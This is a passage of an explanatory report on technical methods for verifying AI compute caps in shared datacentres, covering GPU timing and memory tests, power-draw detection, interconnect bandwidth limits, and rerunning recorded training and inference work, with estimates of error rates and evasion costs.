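*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) considers a verifier that trusts neither the chip nor the computer that controls it. The verifier sends the chip a task, checks the answer and measures how long the chip took. A chip that is secretly running other work should take longer.

Three of their tasks make heavy use of different parts of the chip: searching for numbers that solve a puzzle, doing a long chain of calculations that must be done in order, and multiplying very large tables of numbers. They ran these on an H100 and an older, smaller chip called the T4. When a language model was running on the same chip, the answers to these tasks came later, and larger models generally caused longer delays. Repeating such tasks all day also uses power and slows the permitted work.

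The fourth test checks what is in the chip's memory. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and then, at unpredictable moments, asks for a calculation that depends on it. If the operator has moved the data out to make room for something else, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection. In 550 tests, this added more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to detect. Running a model with 72 billion parameters pushed some of the data out, and the verifier could detect this from the delay.

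The memory test hardly slows other work, but it occupies about three-quarters of the memory on an 80-gigabyte H100, and a busy facility needs that memory for its customers. It might suit chips that the operator claims are idle, since no other work should need their memory. None of the four tests can tell training from inference, because either would delay the answer. Monfared and colleagues also don't quantify false alarms or missed detections.

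### What the error rates mean in a busy facility

A false-positive rate of 3.06% sounds low, but most jobs in a shared facility are innocent. Suppose the facility runs 10,000 permitted jobs that involve no training, plus 10 hidden training jobs. With Rahman and Tajdari's rates, an inspector who tests each job once should expect

true alarms = 10 × 0.989 ≈ 10

false alarms = 10,000 × 0.0306 = 306.

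Any given alarm has a 10 in 316 chance of being real, or about 3%. If the hidden jobs used the hardest disguise, about four alarms would be real and the same 306 would be false.

These rates apply to 30 seconds of readings, and an hour-long job provides 120 such windows. If errors were independent across windows, an inspector who flagged a job after a single alarm would flag about 98% of permitted jobs within the hour. The obvious remedy is to require several alarms in a row, but how well that works depends on why the errors happen.

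| Alarms required in a row | False alarms if errors are independent | False alarms if the same jobs always cause them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306 | 306 |
| 2 | 9 | 306 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 306 |

The last column is probably closer to the truth. A classifier mistakes a job for training because the job resembles training, and it usually still will 30 seconds later. In Kimpson's test, the classifier that flagged prompt-reading as training did so in every window. Watching that job for a week would have produced thousands of alarms and no new evidence. Waiting longer does help with errors caused by passing events, such as a program starting up, and it gives more chances to detect a hidden run.

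Follow-up therefore has to use a different kind of evidence. An inspector could start by comparing each flagged job with the log and the customer's bill, and set aside jobs too small to matter unless they form part of a larger run. The next step could be to examine the traffic between chips or run part of the job again. If this second check wrongly accused 1% of innocent jobs, and for unrelated reasons, the 306 false alarms would fall to about three. (The 1% is invented.)

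If the facility ran that many jobs every week and each follow-up took one inspector a day, the false alarms alone would occupy about 60 inspectors. Follow-ups would also take away much of the privacy. Telemetry reveals nothing about a job's content, but a follow-up may, and 306 of the 316 flagged jobs would belong to people who had done nothing wrong. An inspector can adjust the classifier to raise fewer alarms without retraining it, but it will then miss more of the hidden training.

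For a cap on large runs, the inspector might do better to look at the total share of chip-hours the classifier flags. If all 54 million chip-hours that the example facility reports as customer service really went to customer service, the classifier should flag about 3.1% of them. The table shows the share it would flag if some of those hours went to a forbidden run instead.

| What the customer-service hours contain | Share flagged |
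|---|---|
| Only honest work | 3.1% |
| An undisguised run of 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.3% |
| A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, with 42.6% detection | 8.2% |
| An undisguised run of 10²⁵ FLOP | 15.5% |

The inspector would notice either of the larger runs after establishing the honest rate for that facility to within a few percentage points. The smaller run would be hard to distinguish from a month in which customers sent longer prompts. (The third row assumes that the disguise takes no extra chip-hours. In practice it would, which would raise the share.)

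### From one chip to a production cluster

Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight chips in one machine, and the two studies with current probes tested one chip. A run that breaks a 10²⁵ cap within a quarter would occupy more than 3,000 chips. In some ways a large run should be easier to catch, because its chips must work in step and exchange results. Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6% of disguised training runs that used several chips, even when they left that disguise out of the classifier's training.

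False alarms also increase with the number of chips. One false alarm every 8.8 hours is a good result for a single chip, but at that rate 50,000 chips would raise about 5,700 an hour. The inspector would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips that raise them together for days. But a permitted job can also run on thousands of chips, and if one chip's readings resemble training, all of them may. Rahman and Tajdari didn't test services with many simultaneous users, disguises that rewrite the chip's low-level programs, or chips from companies other than Nvidia.

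One meter for a whole facility would be far simpler than 50,000 probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect the rhythm that large training runs produce in power draw. The chips draw a lot of power while they compute together, then less while they exchange results, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Breakdowns and overheating make the rhythm drift, so the paper uses a method developed for sonar to track it. In simulations, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a 1% false alarm rate. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

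They tried eight ways of hiding training, and only one worked. It concealed training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations, but over a full day they still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, this method increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93% to 267%. If those figures held for a large run, one that would normally take 7 million chip-hours would take 13 to 26 million, which would be very hard to hide even if the records of chip use were mediocre.

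These results all come from simulated power readings, and the simulated facility was simpler than a shared one. The main job normally took 90% of the power used for AI, and even when Kimpson and colleagues tried to hide it among other work, its share never fell below 20%. A hidden run at the example facility might take 6.5%. Some machines that aren't training have a similar rhythm and also trigger the detector. A large enough battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm of a real run. Separate meters for each row of servers would probably help, since a hidden run would make up a larger share of each meter's reading.

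This kind of meter also won't help find undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an outsider couldn't use power patterns to tell a facility of about 10,000 H100s, drawing roughly 10 megawatts, from other large electricity users.

Power is an even weaker guide to how much computation took place. The energy an operation takes depends on the number format, the voltage and even the numbers involved, all of which the operator controls. An operator could do the declared work cheaply and spend the saved energy on something else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive a limit on how much computation could be hidden this way. Leaving out the uncertainty about overheads such as cooling, it is

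hidden share = declared share × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation,

unless the chips lack the spare time to do that much. Suppose the declared work takes up half the facility's capacity, each of its operations could cost between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy, and a hidden operation could cost as little as 0.6. The hidden share could then be 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or a third of the facility's capacity.

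Their measurements on Nvidia's A100 gave worse results than that. In the worst case the limit was 116% of capacity, which is possible because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. They also found a schedule that would actually hide at least 41%. When the verifier could rerun the declared work under the same conditions, with other restrictions in place, the limit fell to 5.9% of the chips' peak speed. At the example facility, that would still be 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a quarter, more than twice a cap of 10²⁵. Even under the best conditions, total power use could help to verify a cap of 10²⁶ at this facility but not one of 10²⁵.

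In a facility that also does permitted training, better sensors won't show whether a run broke the cap. In the example accounts, permitted training and experiments take 43.2 million chip-hours. Even if a perfect detector flagged all the training in those hours, the inspector wouldn't know whether it consisted of fifty small runs or one that broke the cap. Classification can help confirm that the hours labelled as inference or idle contain no training. To add up the permitted runs, the inspector has to know which chips worked together and which weights each job started from.

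Reinforcement learning is even harder to identify, and none of these studies lists it among the training it tested. If a developer generates ten attempts and trains on one, about 77% of the computation is inference. On a chip that does both, undisguised reinforcement learning would look rather like the disguise that both classifiers handled worst, in which a few weight updates are mixed into a lot of inference. A developer can also generate the attempts on separate chips that never update any weights. A classifier would correctly label this work as inference, so if the cap counts generated attempts, the inspector would still have to trace where the outputs went.

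## Limiting the links between chips so that a permitted cluster cannot train at scale

A verifier can have the operator rewire part of the facility so that a large training run there would be impractically slow, instead of watching the chips for signs of training. The operator divides the chips it reserves for inference into small groups, with fast links within each group but very little bandwidth between groups. That bandwidth is enough to serve customers, who mostly send and receive text, but far less than what is needed to pretrain one model on thousands of chips.

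*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) traces the idea of limiting the links between groups of chips to Kulp and colleagues (2024), who called such a group a "fixed set". Scher and Thiergart then developed the theory further. They give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and an outside connection that can carry requests and answers but not the data chips exchange during training. They consider this approach especially promising because it needs only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but wouldn't have to see any code.

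A limiter controls only how much data passes, so the operator can encrypt everything that goes through it, and the verifier learns almost nothing about the operator's customers. Network taps, such as those in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), instead record evidence of what the data was.

### How much traffic training and inference need

In pretraining, a developer usually runs many copies of the model at once, each on its own chips and with its own share of the text. Each copy processes a batch of text and calculates proposed changes to the weights, called gradients, with one number for each weight. The copies then combine their gradients so that all start the next step with the same weights.

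Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. If each gradient takes two bytes,

gradients per step = 671 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.34 terabytes.

Each copy has to send and receive about that much. If a step takes 10 seconds,

training traffic ≈ 2 × 1.34 × 10¹² ÷ 10 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second.

Copies that serve customers don't need to communicate with each other at all. Each one only receives prompts and returns answers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume that a chip processes up to 10,000 tokens a second and that a token takes two bytes, so for a group of 72 chips

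inference traffic ≈ 72 × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second.

Training needs about 10¹¹ bytes a second and inference needs about 10⁶. Both figures rest on rough assumptions, but the gap would still be very large if one of those assumptions were wrong by a factor of ten.

### The prototypes

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on four A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in two machines connected by a link of about 12 gigabytes a second. They installed software on each machine to record the traffic, then ran training and inference. Aaron Scher, who helped develop the idea, supervised the project, so the test isn't independent.

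| Work | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training (models of 8 billion and 3.7 billion parameters) | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Low-communication training (8 billion parameters) | Almost none, with bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Generating short videos | Below 1 MB/s, with longer gaps between bursts |
| Generating text | About 10 KB/s on average |

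Generating images and video needed far less traffic than training, despite an earlier concern that it might need as much. A chip spends so long producing each picture or clip that it has little to send.

Based on these results, they chose a limit of 1 MB/s. The ordinary training run exchanged more than 10 terabytes, which would take at least 116 days at that rate, compared with less than an hour and a half at the speeds they recorded without a limit.

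The low-communication run used DiLoCo, a published method in which each machine trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the machines combine their changes. With 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 GB. The bursts of traffic during exchanges were still far above 1 MB/s, so the monitor easily detected the run.

Detecting such a run is easier than preventing it. Sending 100 GB at 1 MB/s would take about 28 hours, roughly 20 times as long as the hour and a half for ordinary training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that a reasonable limit would slow training by something like 100 times. A 20-fold slowdown would still ruin most large projects, but this figure comes from a tiny model on two machines, and the slowdown for a large run could be quite different.

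They also set an alarm for more than 2 GB of traffic in an hour, because their monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds and could miss short bursts. An image service that ran at its peak of 700 KB/s for a full hour would send 2.5 GB and set off the alarm, so a busy but legitimate service would need a higher limit.

The prototype's biggest weakness is that the monitoring software runs on the operator's own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say an average developer could falsify its reports without much effort. They suggest the prototype as a voluntary measure that companies could adopt within a few weeks, but a verifier that doesn't trust the operator would need separate hardware.

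Amodo Design, which builds and tests hardware for AI verification, has made a prototype closer to that. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that it uses data processing units (DPUs) to limit the traffic of individual trays, the removable units in a rack that hold a few chips each. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes DPUs as programmable network processors that sit between a server's network connection and its main processor. Limiting traffic on a separate processor is an improvement on software that shares a machine with the operator's programs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the work a success, but they give no speeds or error rates and mention no attempt to defeat the prototype.

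### Choosing the size of a group

Limiting the links between groups of chips doesn't stop training inside a group, so each group has to be too small to break the cap on its own, even over a long run. The table uses 40% utilisation. The 8-bit speed of a GB200 rack in its last row comes from *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a proposal by Lucid Computing, which is developing such a system.

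| Group | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 72 H100s | 1.1 years | 11 years |
| 128 H100s | 7.5 months | 6.3 years |
| 72 GB200s | 40 days | 1.1 years |

Any of these groups would probably be small enough under a cap of 10²⁵. But one modern rack could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ in six weeks without sending anything to another rack, so the verifier would need much smaller groups to enforce that cap.

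But a group also has to be large enough to run the models that customers want. Lucid Computing assumes a leading model has 6 trillion parameters, or 6 terabytes at one byte per parameter. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone would fill 75 of them. A group of 72 GB200s has 13.5 terabytes and can hold the model comfortably. At 10²⁴ FLOP, there may be no group size that can run this model and still rule out a violation. New chips will make this worse unless their memory grows faster than their speed.

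### Setting the limit and loading models

The traffic limit should be just above what the most demanding permitted work needs. Proposed limits differ by a factor of more than 1,000, largely because they are based on different kinds of permitted work.

Joshua Clymer, in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, bases his estimate on Google, which processes 480 trillion tokens a month on computing power equal to about 3 million H100s. Spread over racks of 100 H100-equivalents, that is about 6,200 tokens a second per rack, or roughly 20 KB/s. He suggests a limit of 100 KB/s. The 20 KB/s figure is an average for one company and assumes that the chips handle only text.

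Lucid Computing estimates that a rack of 72 GB200s could read at most 450,000 tokens a second, which is 1.8 MB/s of text, or 5 to 6 MB/s with the extra data that networks add. If customers sent a lot of images, the rack might need 30 to 60 MB/s. It therefore recommends a limit of 125 MB/s in each direction, averaged over a minute, so that honest operators never notice the limit.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose 1 MB/s, which falls between these. That limit suited machines with two chips each, but they estimate that a busy group of 72 would need 1.4 MB/s, so it can't be a general rule.

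The table shows what each limit would mean for the 671-billion-parameter model. Loading assumes one byte per parameter.

| Limit per group | One exchange of gradients | Loading the model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 KB/s | 155 days | 78 days |
| 1 MB/s | 16 days | 8 days |
| 125 MB/s | 3 hours | 1.5 hours |

Even the loosest limit turns a 10-second training step into three hours. But the tighter limits also make it impractical to load a model, which an honest operator has to do whenever it starts a group or releases a new version. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest averaging traffic over a longer period, allowing rare bursts, or loading models through a server that the verifier trusts. That server would check the weights against an approved list and then send them at full speed.

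The trusted server seems by far the best of these options. An allowance for bursts would let in any data of the right size, including the weights of a model still in training. With a trusted server, the verifier can tightly limit all other data, though the operator has to submit each new model for approval before customers can use it.

### Installing and inspecting the equipment

The operator first has to disconnect the fast network between groups. Clymer puts its speed at about 400 GB/s between racks and suggests replacing it with ordinary copper connections of around 100 MB/s. A limiter on each group's remaining connection can then reduce the speed further. He thinks governments could make both changes securely with a year's notice.

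If the 50,000-chip facility reserved half its chips for inference, it would have about 350 groups of 72, each with at least one limiter. The verifier might suspect that a limiter built by the operator secretly lets more data through, and the operator might suspect that one built by the verifier copies customers' data. Lucid Computing suggests that each side could build its own limiter, with the two installed in series. The slower device then sets the speed, so neither side can loosen the limit alone.

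Inspectors must also check that no other connections exist. Lucid Computing proposes that they open the servers at least once to look for undeclared network parts, particularly wireless ones, then rely on locked enclosures, cameras and surprise visits. Servers usually have a second, slower network that staff use to manage them, and a full check has to include it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor covered only the main network connection and the links inside each machine.

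This inspection is simpler than most others a compute cap requires. An inspector with a wiring plan can trace a cable without understanding AI, and a broken seal is a fairly clear sign that something is wrong. But Lucid Computing says its proposal does not include a full analysis of physical security, and the company has not yet built the system or had anyone try to defeat it.

Some AI companies already limit network traffic for security. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Anthropic limits outgoing data to make its models' weights harder to steal. Operators may therefore accept equipment that limits traffic more readily than they would accept inspectors who read their code.

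### What the operator gives up

Lucid Computing says its hardest requirement for developers is turning each group into a "pure inference appliance" that may only receive requests and return answers. To search the web or run code, a model has to describe the action in its answer, and a program outside the group carries it out and sends the result back as a new request. Lucid Computing expects this to take only modest engineering for ordinary text services. It would be much more disruptive for researchers, who often install software as they go and fix problems directly on the machine.

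The operator also loses flexibility, because it can no longer serve customers by day and run experiments on the same chips at night. If customer demand falls, the capped chips may sit idle.

In return, the operator could pass the compute accounting check more easily. If the limits made training across groups impossible, inspectors could leave the half of the example facility with limited links out of the compute total. The other 25,000 chips could deliver about 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, so 13% of their hours could go unexplained under a 10²⁵ FLOP cap, compared with 6.5% when the whole facility is counted. Inspectors would still have to check the training and experiments on those 25,000 chips by other means, since permitted research often needs fast links too.

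### Training that needs less traffic

The limits work only as long as large training runs need much more traffic than inference, and researchers have been narrowing that gap for years, many of them simply to train models over slow connections. Clymer estimates that training copies of a model separately and combining them occasionally can cut traffic by a factor of at least 1,000 without much loss of performance, and that compressing the data can cut it by a factor of around 100. If the two savings multiplied fully, they would close the whole 100,000-fold gap. He thinks each method could plausibly keep training near the frontier's efficiency under tight limits, though he thinks compression would need more research first.

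Lucid Computing is more optimistic. It estimates that its design would make a forbidden run take at least 350 times as many chip-hours, even with the best published methods, and more likely 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. In its example, a run of about 10²⁷ FLOP that normally takes 69 million chip-hours would take 370 times as many, or about four years on 720,000 chips.

The estimate depends on the forbidden model being too large for one group. Lucid Computing imagines a developer training a model of 60 trillion parameters, ten times the size of the largest model the groups are meant to run. Training needs memory for gradients and other working data as well as the parameters, so this model would take 480 terabytes, or the memory of 36 racks. The racks would have to exchange data constantly, even to run a single copy. To make exchanges between groups harder, an approved router would send each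 incoming request to a random group, so that one group couldn't reliably send data to another. An auditor would decide which groups each router serves, because a developer who controlled this could undo much of the effect.

Those figures call for some caution, because an AI model, Claude, produced the analysis behind them and Lucid Computing is developing the product they favour. They are also of little use for judging a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. A run just under that cap could train a model of 200 billion parameters, which on Lucid Computing's own assumptions needs only 1.6 terabytes of memory for training. The model would fit easily in one rack, which removes the main obstacle to training it.

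Suppose each rack trained its own copy of that model and combined its changes with the others every 500 steps, as in the DiLoCo test. The changes total about 400 GB at two bytes per weight. If a step takes 10 seconds, the racks compute for 83 minutes between exchanges. Under a limit of 125 MB/s, each exchange would add 53 minutes, so the run would take only about 1.6 times as long. Under a limit of 1 MB/s, an exchange would take 4.6 days and the run about 80 times as long. These estimates ignore the random router and assume that the method works as well on hundreds of racks as it does in small tests. Even so, a limit that no honest operator would notice seems too loose to enforce a 10²⁵ cap.

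Fine-tuning can need even less traffic. In a method called LoRA, a developer trains a small set of weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If that set were 1% of the size of the 671-billion-parameter model, its gradients would take up 13 GB instead of 1.34 terabytes, and sending them under a 125 MB/s limit would take less than two minutes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test LoRA, and they warn that the limits may not be effective against it. This possible weakness matters most for rules that also restrict further training of existing models.

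### Why reinforcement learning weakens the method

Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem because most of its compute can go to inference, and a capped group of chips can generate attempts at a task as efficiently as it serves customers. The weight updates still need fast links, but they may use only a small part of the total compute.

Clymer, who spent about a week on the question, concludes that the inference checks prototyped so far would probably be ineffective against RL, and that without stronger ones training would hardly slow. He assumes that a developer has a small amount of computing power outside the verifier's control, perhaps 5%, and could update the weights there. He notes that intelligence agencies' past estimates of other countries' hidden military equipment had a median error of 15%. Developers would have difficulty moving attempts and new weights through the limited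 links, but he thinks they could probably overcome this.

Lucid Computing's estimate covers only the pretraining of models larger than those the facility may run, so Clymer's conclusion doesn't contradict it. Lucid Computing leaves RL inside a group to later, stricter checks. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list RL among the methods that might defeat the limits and recommend testing it.

A shared facility makes this even harder, because fast chips for permitted training are in the same building. A developer might not need a secret site, so inspectors would have to check what data the permitted training jobs used as well as how many hours they ran.

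How much this weakens the limits depends on how the cap is worded. If the cap covers only pretraining, RL isn't a violation and the limits still serve their main purpose. If the cap counts the compute used to generate attempts, the link-limited chips could do most of a forbidden run. At 10% utilisation, the example facility's 25,000 link-limited chips could use 10²⁵ FLOP generating attempts in about 47 days. If the cap is worded this way, inspectors have to include those chips in their compute accounts.

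Clymer thinks at least one of three additions would be necessary:

- proof that declared inference accounts for more than 95% of the computation or memory in the capped groups
- erasing the groups' memory every few minutes, so that an unapproved model can't remain there
- rerunning enough of the declared work, accurately enough, that less than 0.01% of the outgoing traffic could be anything else.

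He estimated that such measures could slow training by at least a year, assuming AI systems don't speed up the search for better training methods. If they do, he was unsure that any limit on communication would hold. No prototype he knew of met these thresholds, and he called it an open question whether governments could put such checks in place quickly. In a later note, he said he now thought this was feasible and expected prototypes of some of these measures within a few months.

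One reader objected that rerunning a company's work would mean giving its model to an adversary. Clymer agreed that this was a big downside. He pointed to research on splitting a model into a small private part and a larger part that is useless without it, so that the verifier never needs the whole model.

Another reader suggested checking that every model in the chips' memory matches one on an approved list. This would directly obstruct RL, which keeps changing the weights, but the verifier would have to run software on the operator's machines. The same reader proposed inspecting companies' internal documents and banning the release of new models. Clymer accepted these measures as valid, but he had looked for methods that hardware could enforce without anyone having to trust the existing chips. He considers that the right standard for an international agreement. A domestic regulator can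 compel access, so it could add these checks much sooner.

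## Checking that the records are true

Most of the records an inspector relies on, including the workload log and the chips' telemetry, come from machines the operator controls. An operator hiding a training run could alter all these records so that they agree with each other.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. To check the records, the verifier can instead have some of the recorded work rerun on other machines, ask for a mathematical proof that the work was done as recorded, or rely on hardware that signs its own records.

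### Rerunning parts of a training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to check training records without showing them to the verifier. It relies on hashes, which are short numbers that a computer calculates from files. Any change to a file changes its hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. An operator can therefore hand over the hash of a secret file today and prove next year that the file has not changed.

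1. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights that is in its memory. The operator stores this snapshot, and the firmware keeps its hash where the operator can't change it.
2. For each training run, the operator stores a training transcript. This contains the settings, the training data in order of use, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights from different points in the run. The verifier receives only hashes of the transcript.
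3. The verifier picks chips at random from the register, reads the snapshot hashes and examines the chips for tampering.
4. For each snapshot, the operator has to identify the transcript of the run that produced it.
5. The operator loads the transcript into a trusted cluster, a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. The verifier chooses pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. The cluster starts from the first, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the second.
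6. If the transcript passes, the cluster works out whether the run complied with the cap and reports only the answer.

The snapshots have to be taken at random times because an operator who knew when the next one was due could load harmless weights just before it. Each snapshot contains millions or billions of numbers that depend on everything the run has done so far, so a different run would almost never produce the same numbers.

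The verifier doesn't need to check every snapshot. If a share p of them would expose a violation and the verifier checks n at random,

chance of catching the violation = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the 50,000-chip facility uses about 14 million chip-hours to train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, under a cap of 10²⁵. Snapshots from the first half of the run don't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped before reaching the cap. The second half takes 7 million of the quarter's 108 million chip-hours, so each snapshot has about a 6.5% chance of falling in it. If the verifier checks 50 snapshots, the chance of catching the violation is 1 − 0.935⁵⁰, or about 97%. If the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and the run is again twice the limit, the chance per snapshot is only 0.65%, and 50 snapshots give a 28% chance of catching the violation. The verifier would need about 460 snapshots to reach 95%.

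The 97% figure assumes that every false transcript fails the test. If the test caught a random half of them, the figure would fall to 81%. If the operator had found a kind of fake that always passes, checking more snapshots wouldn't help.

Inspectors also have to examine a lot of chips to find enough snapshots, because many chips won't have a relevant one. Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year for a 90% chance of catching a run of twice the limit within 30 days of its end. He assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average.

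| Limit (FLOP) | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

For a limit of about 10²⁵ FLOP and 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimates that 232,000 inspections a year would be needed. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But he wrote this in 2023, and AI chip capacity has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, so the number needed today is probably higher.

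### Faked transcripts and what reruns cost

Shavit's scheme adapts the older idea of proof of learning, in which a developer uses the history of a training run to prove that it trained the model. Other researchers have found ways to fake such histories. Checking a compute cap is harder, because the operator knows the true history and can use it to build the fake. The operator may also be willing to use more compute on the fake than it used on the original run. Shavit leaves a provably secure test as an open problem.

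He suggests several defences. The operator could commit to its data and settings before the run starts, when it can't yet know which weights a snapshot will capture. Each run could be required to start from random weights that a known program generates from a short number, so that the operator can't report one long run as several short ones. The verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, since the operator must hand over its hashes before learning how the verifier will check them.

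*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds a test that relies on how a model tends to fit a piece of data unusually well for a while after training on it. A verifier can use this to check whether the data listed in a transcript really went into the model. The paper's procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including every known attack on proof of learning, but an operator trying to break a treaty would invent new ones.

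Under a compute cap, the operator is more likely to leave training out of the transcript than to add data it never used. Testing the listed data won't reveal what is missing from the list. Rerunning a segment might, because a rerun that lacks some of the original steps shouldn't end near the recorded checkpoint.

Reruns take a lot of compute. If a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has 500 segments, rerunning five of them takes 1% of the original compute, which would keep a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s busy for about three days. If a tenth of the segments were false, five reruns would have only a 41% chance of including a false one. Shavit notes that operators would accept an overhead of 1% much more easily than one of 20%. Checkpoints also need storage. Each checkpoint of a 200-billion-parameter model might take 1.6 terabytes, or 800 terabytes for the whole run.

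Reinforcement learning complicates these checks too, because the model produces training data during the run. Shavit says it isn't obvious how an operator could commit to that data in advance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) makes the same objection to the protocol from Choi and colleagues. The operator could store the model's outputs as they are generated, and the verifier could check them like any other inference, but the verifier would then need separate tests for the inference and the training in a single run.

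A developer could also provide a cryptographic proof that a training run followed its stated steps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes this for further training of existing models. The proof would show which batches of data and which weight updates the developer used, while separate records would show where the data came from. The verifier needs these records because even a valid proof would be misleading if the dataset were mislabelled.

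AI chips in shared facilities also do work such as climate modelling, which produces no model weights to save. Shavit saw no straightforward way for firmware to tell such jobs from training, so he would let some chips run without the logging. His guarantee would therefore cover only the chips the operator lets the verifier monitor. At the example facility, exempting 10% of the chips would leave 10.8 million chip-hours a quarter uncovered, enough for a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

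### Recording and rerunning inference

Half of the example facility's hours go to serving customers. To check this work, the verifier needs a record of incoming and outgoing data that the operator can't rewrite later. Baker and colleagues consider where to put network taps to make such a record. Tapping the connections between a chip and its memory would reveal the most, but these carry terabytes a second and would be very difficult to tap. Connections between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second and are easier to modify, though a tap there can't record what happens inside a server.

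*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes putting the taps on every cable that leaves the facility.

1. A device on the cable overwrites parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either.
2. A second processor calculates hashes of the contents and sends them to the verifier. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of this signal, so the operator can confirm that the verifier gets nothing but hashes.
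3. The operator stores the original requests and answers.
4. The verifier later chooses some hashes at random, and the operator loads the matching requests and answers, along with the model, into a secure cluster.
5. The cluster runs the model on each request and compares the result with the recorded answer.

When the first device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other. The checking cluster needs the same protection, and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests repeating the computations on separate machines and comparing the results.

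Nobody has yet tested the complete tap. The paper estimates that a demonstration would take a small team of engineers a few months and require fairly cheap parts. The method also depends on the taps covering every route out of the building. Radio signals, power lines and even heat could carry messages out, so the verifier would have to monitor the site physically.

### Why the same computation gives different answers

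A rerun should ideally match the original exactly, but it often doesn't, because computers round numbers as they go, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, the sum rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

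AI chips split long sums into many parts, and the order in which they add the parts can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is processing together. Different orders can give slightly different totals. These small differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses, and everything after that token may then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model set to always choose its most likely token produced 80 different answers when given the same prompt 1,000 times.

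Karvonen and colleagues allow for these differences statistically. Models normally pick tokens partly at random, but if the operator and verifier use the same seed (the number that starts the random-number generator), they should get nearly the same tokens. The verifier runs the whole recorded answer through the model at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating it, and checks which token the model would have picked at each position. More than 98% of tokens match. Where they don't, usually only two or three tokens are plausible. The verifier scores how far the operator's tokens are from its own and compares the result with scores from honest runs.

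With 300 tokens, this method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a version compressed to 4-bit numbers. That is useful for compute accounting because an operator could serve customers with the compressed version, report the hours the full model would have needed, and use the time saved to train something else. But the method becomes less sensitive if the verifier has to accept honest runs from several types of chip. In one test with mixed chips and a 30-billion-parameter model, a slight change in how randomly the model chose its tokens was hard to tell from the effects of ordinary rounding.

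In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) of MIRI tries to remove the need for any tolerance. Cankaya found that most of the apparent randomness disappears if the verifier knows the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model is divided among chips, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size normally changes while the service is running, and logging it takes one extra number per step. Some programs for compressed models still gave different results, because the order in which they add numbers depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

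The verifier may not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how several Nvidia chips round numbers. In one test on part of a 4-billion-parameter model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values. So far, this works only for Nvidia chips and only for inference. Training often adds numbers in an unpredictable order, but some alternatives use a predictable order, and some leading developers already prefer them.

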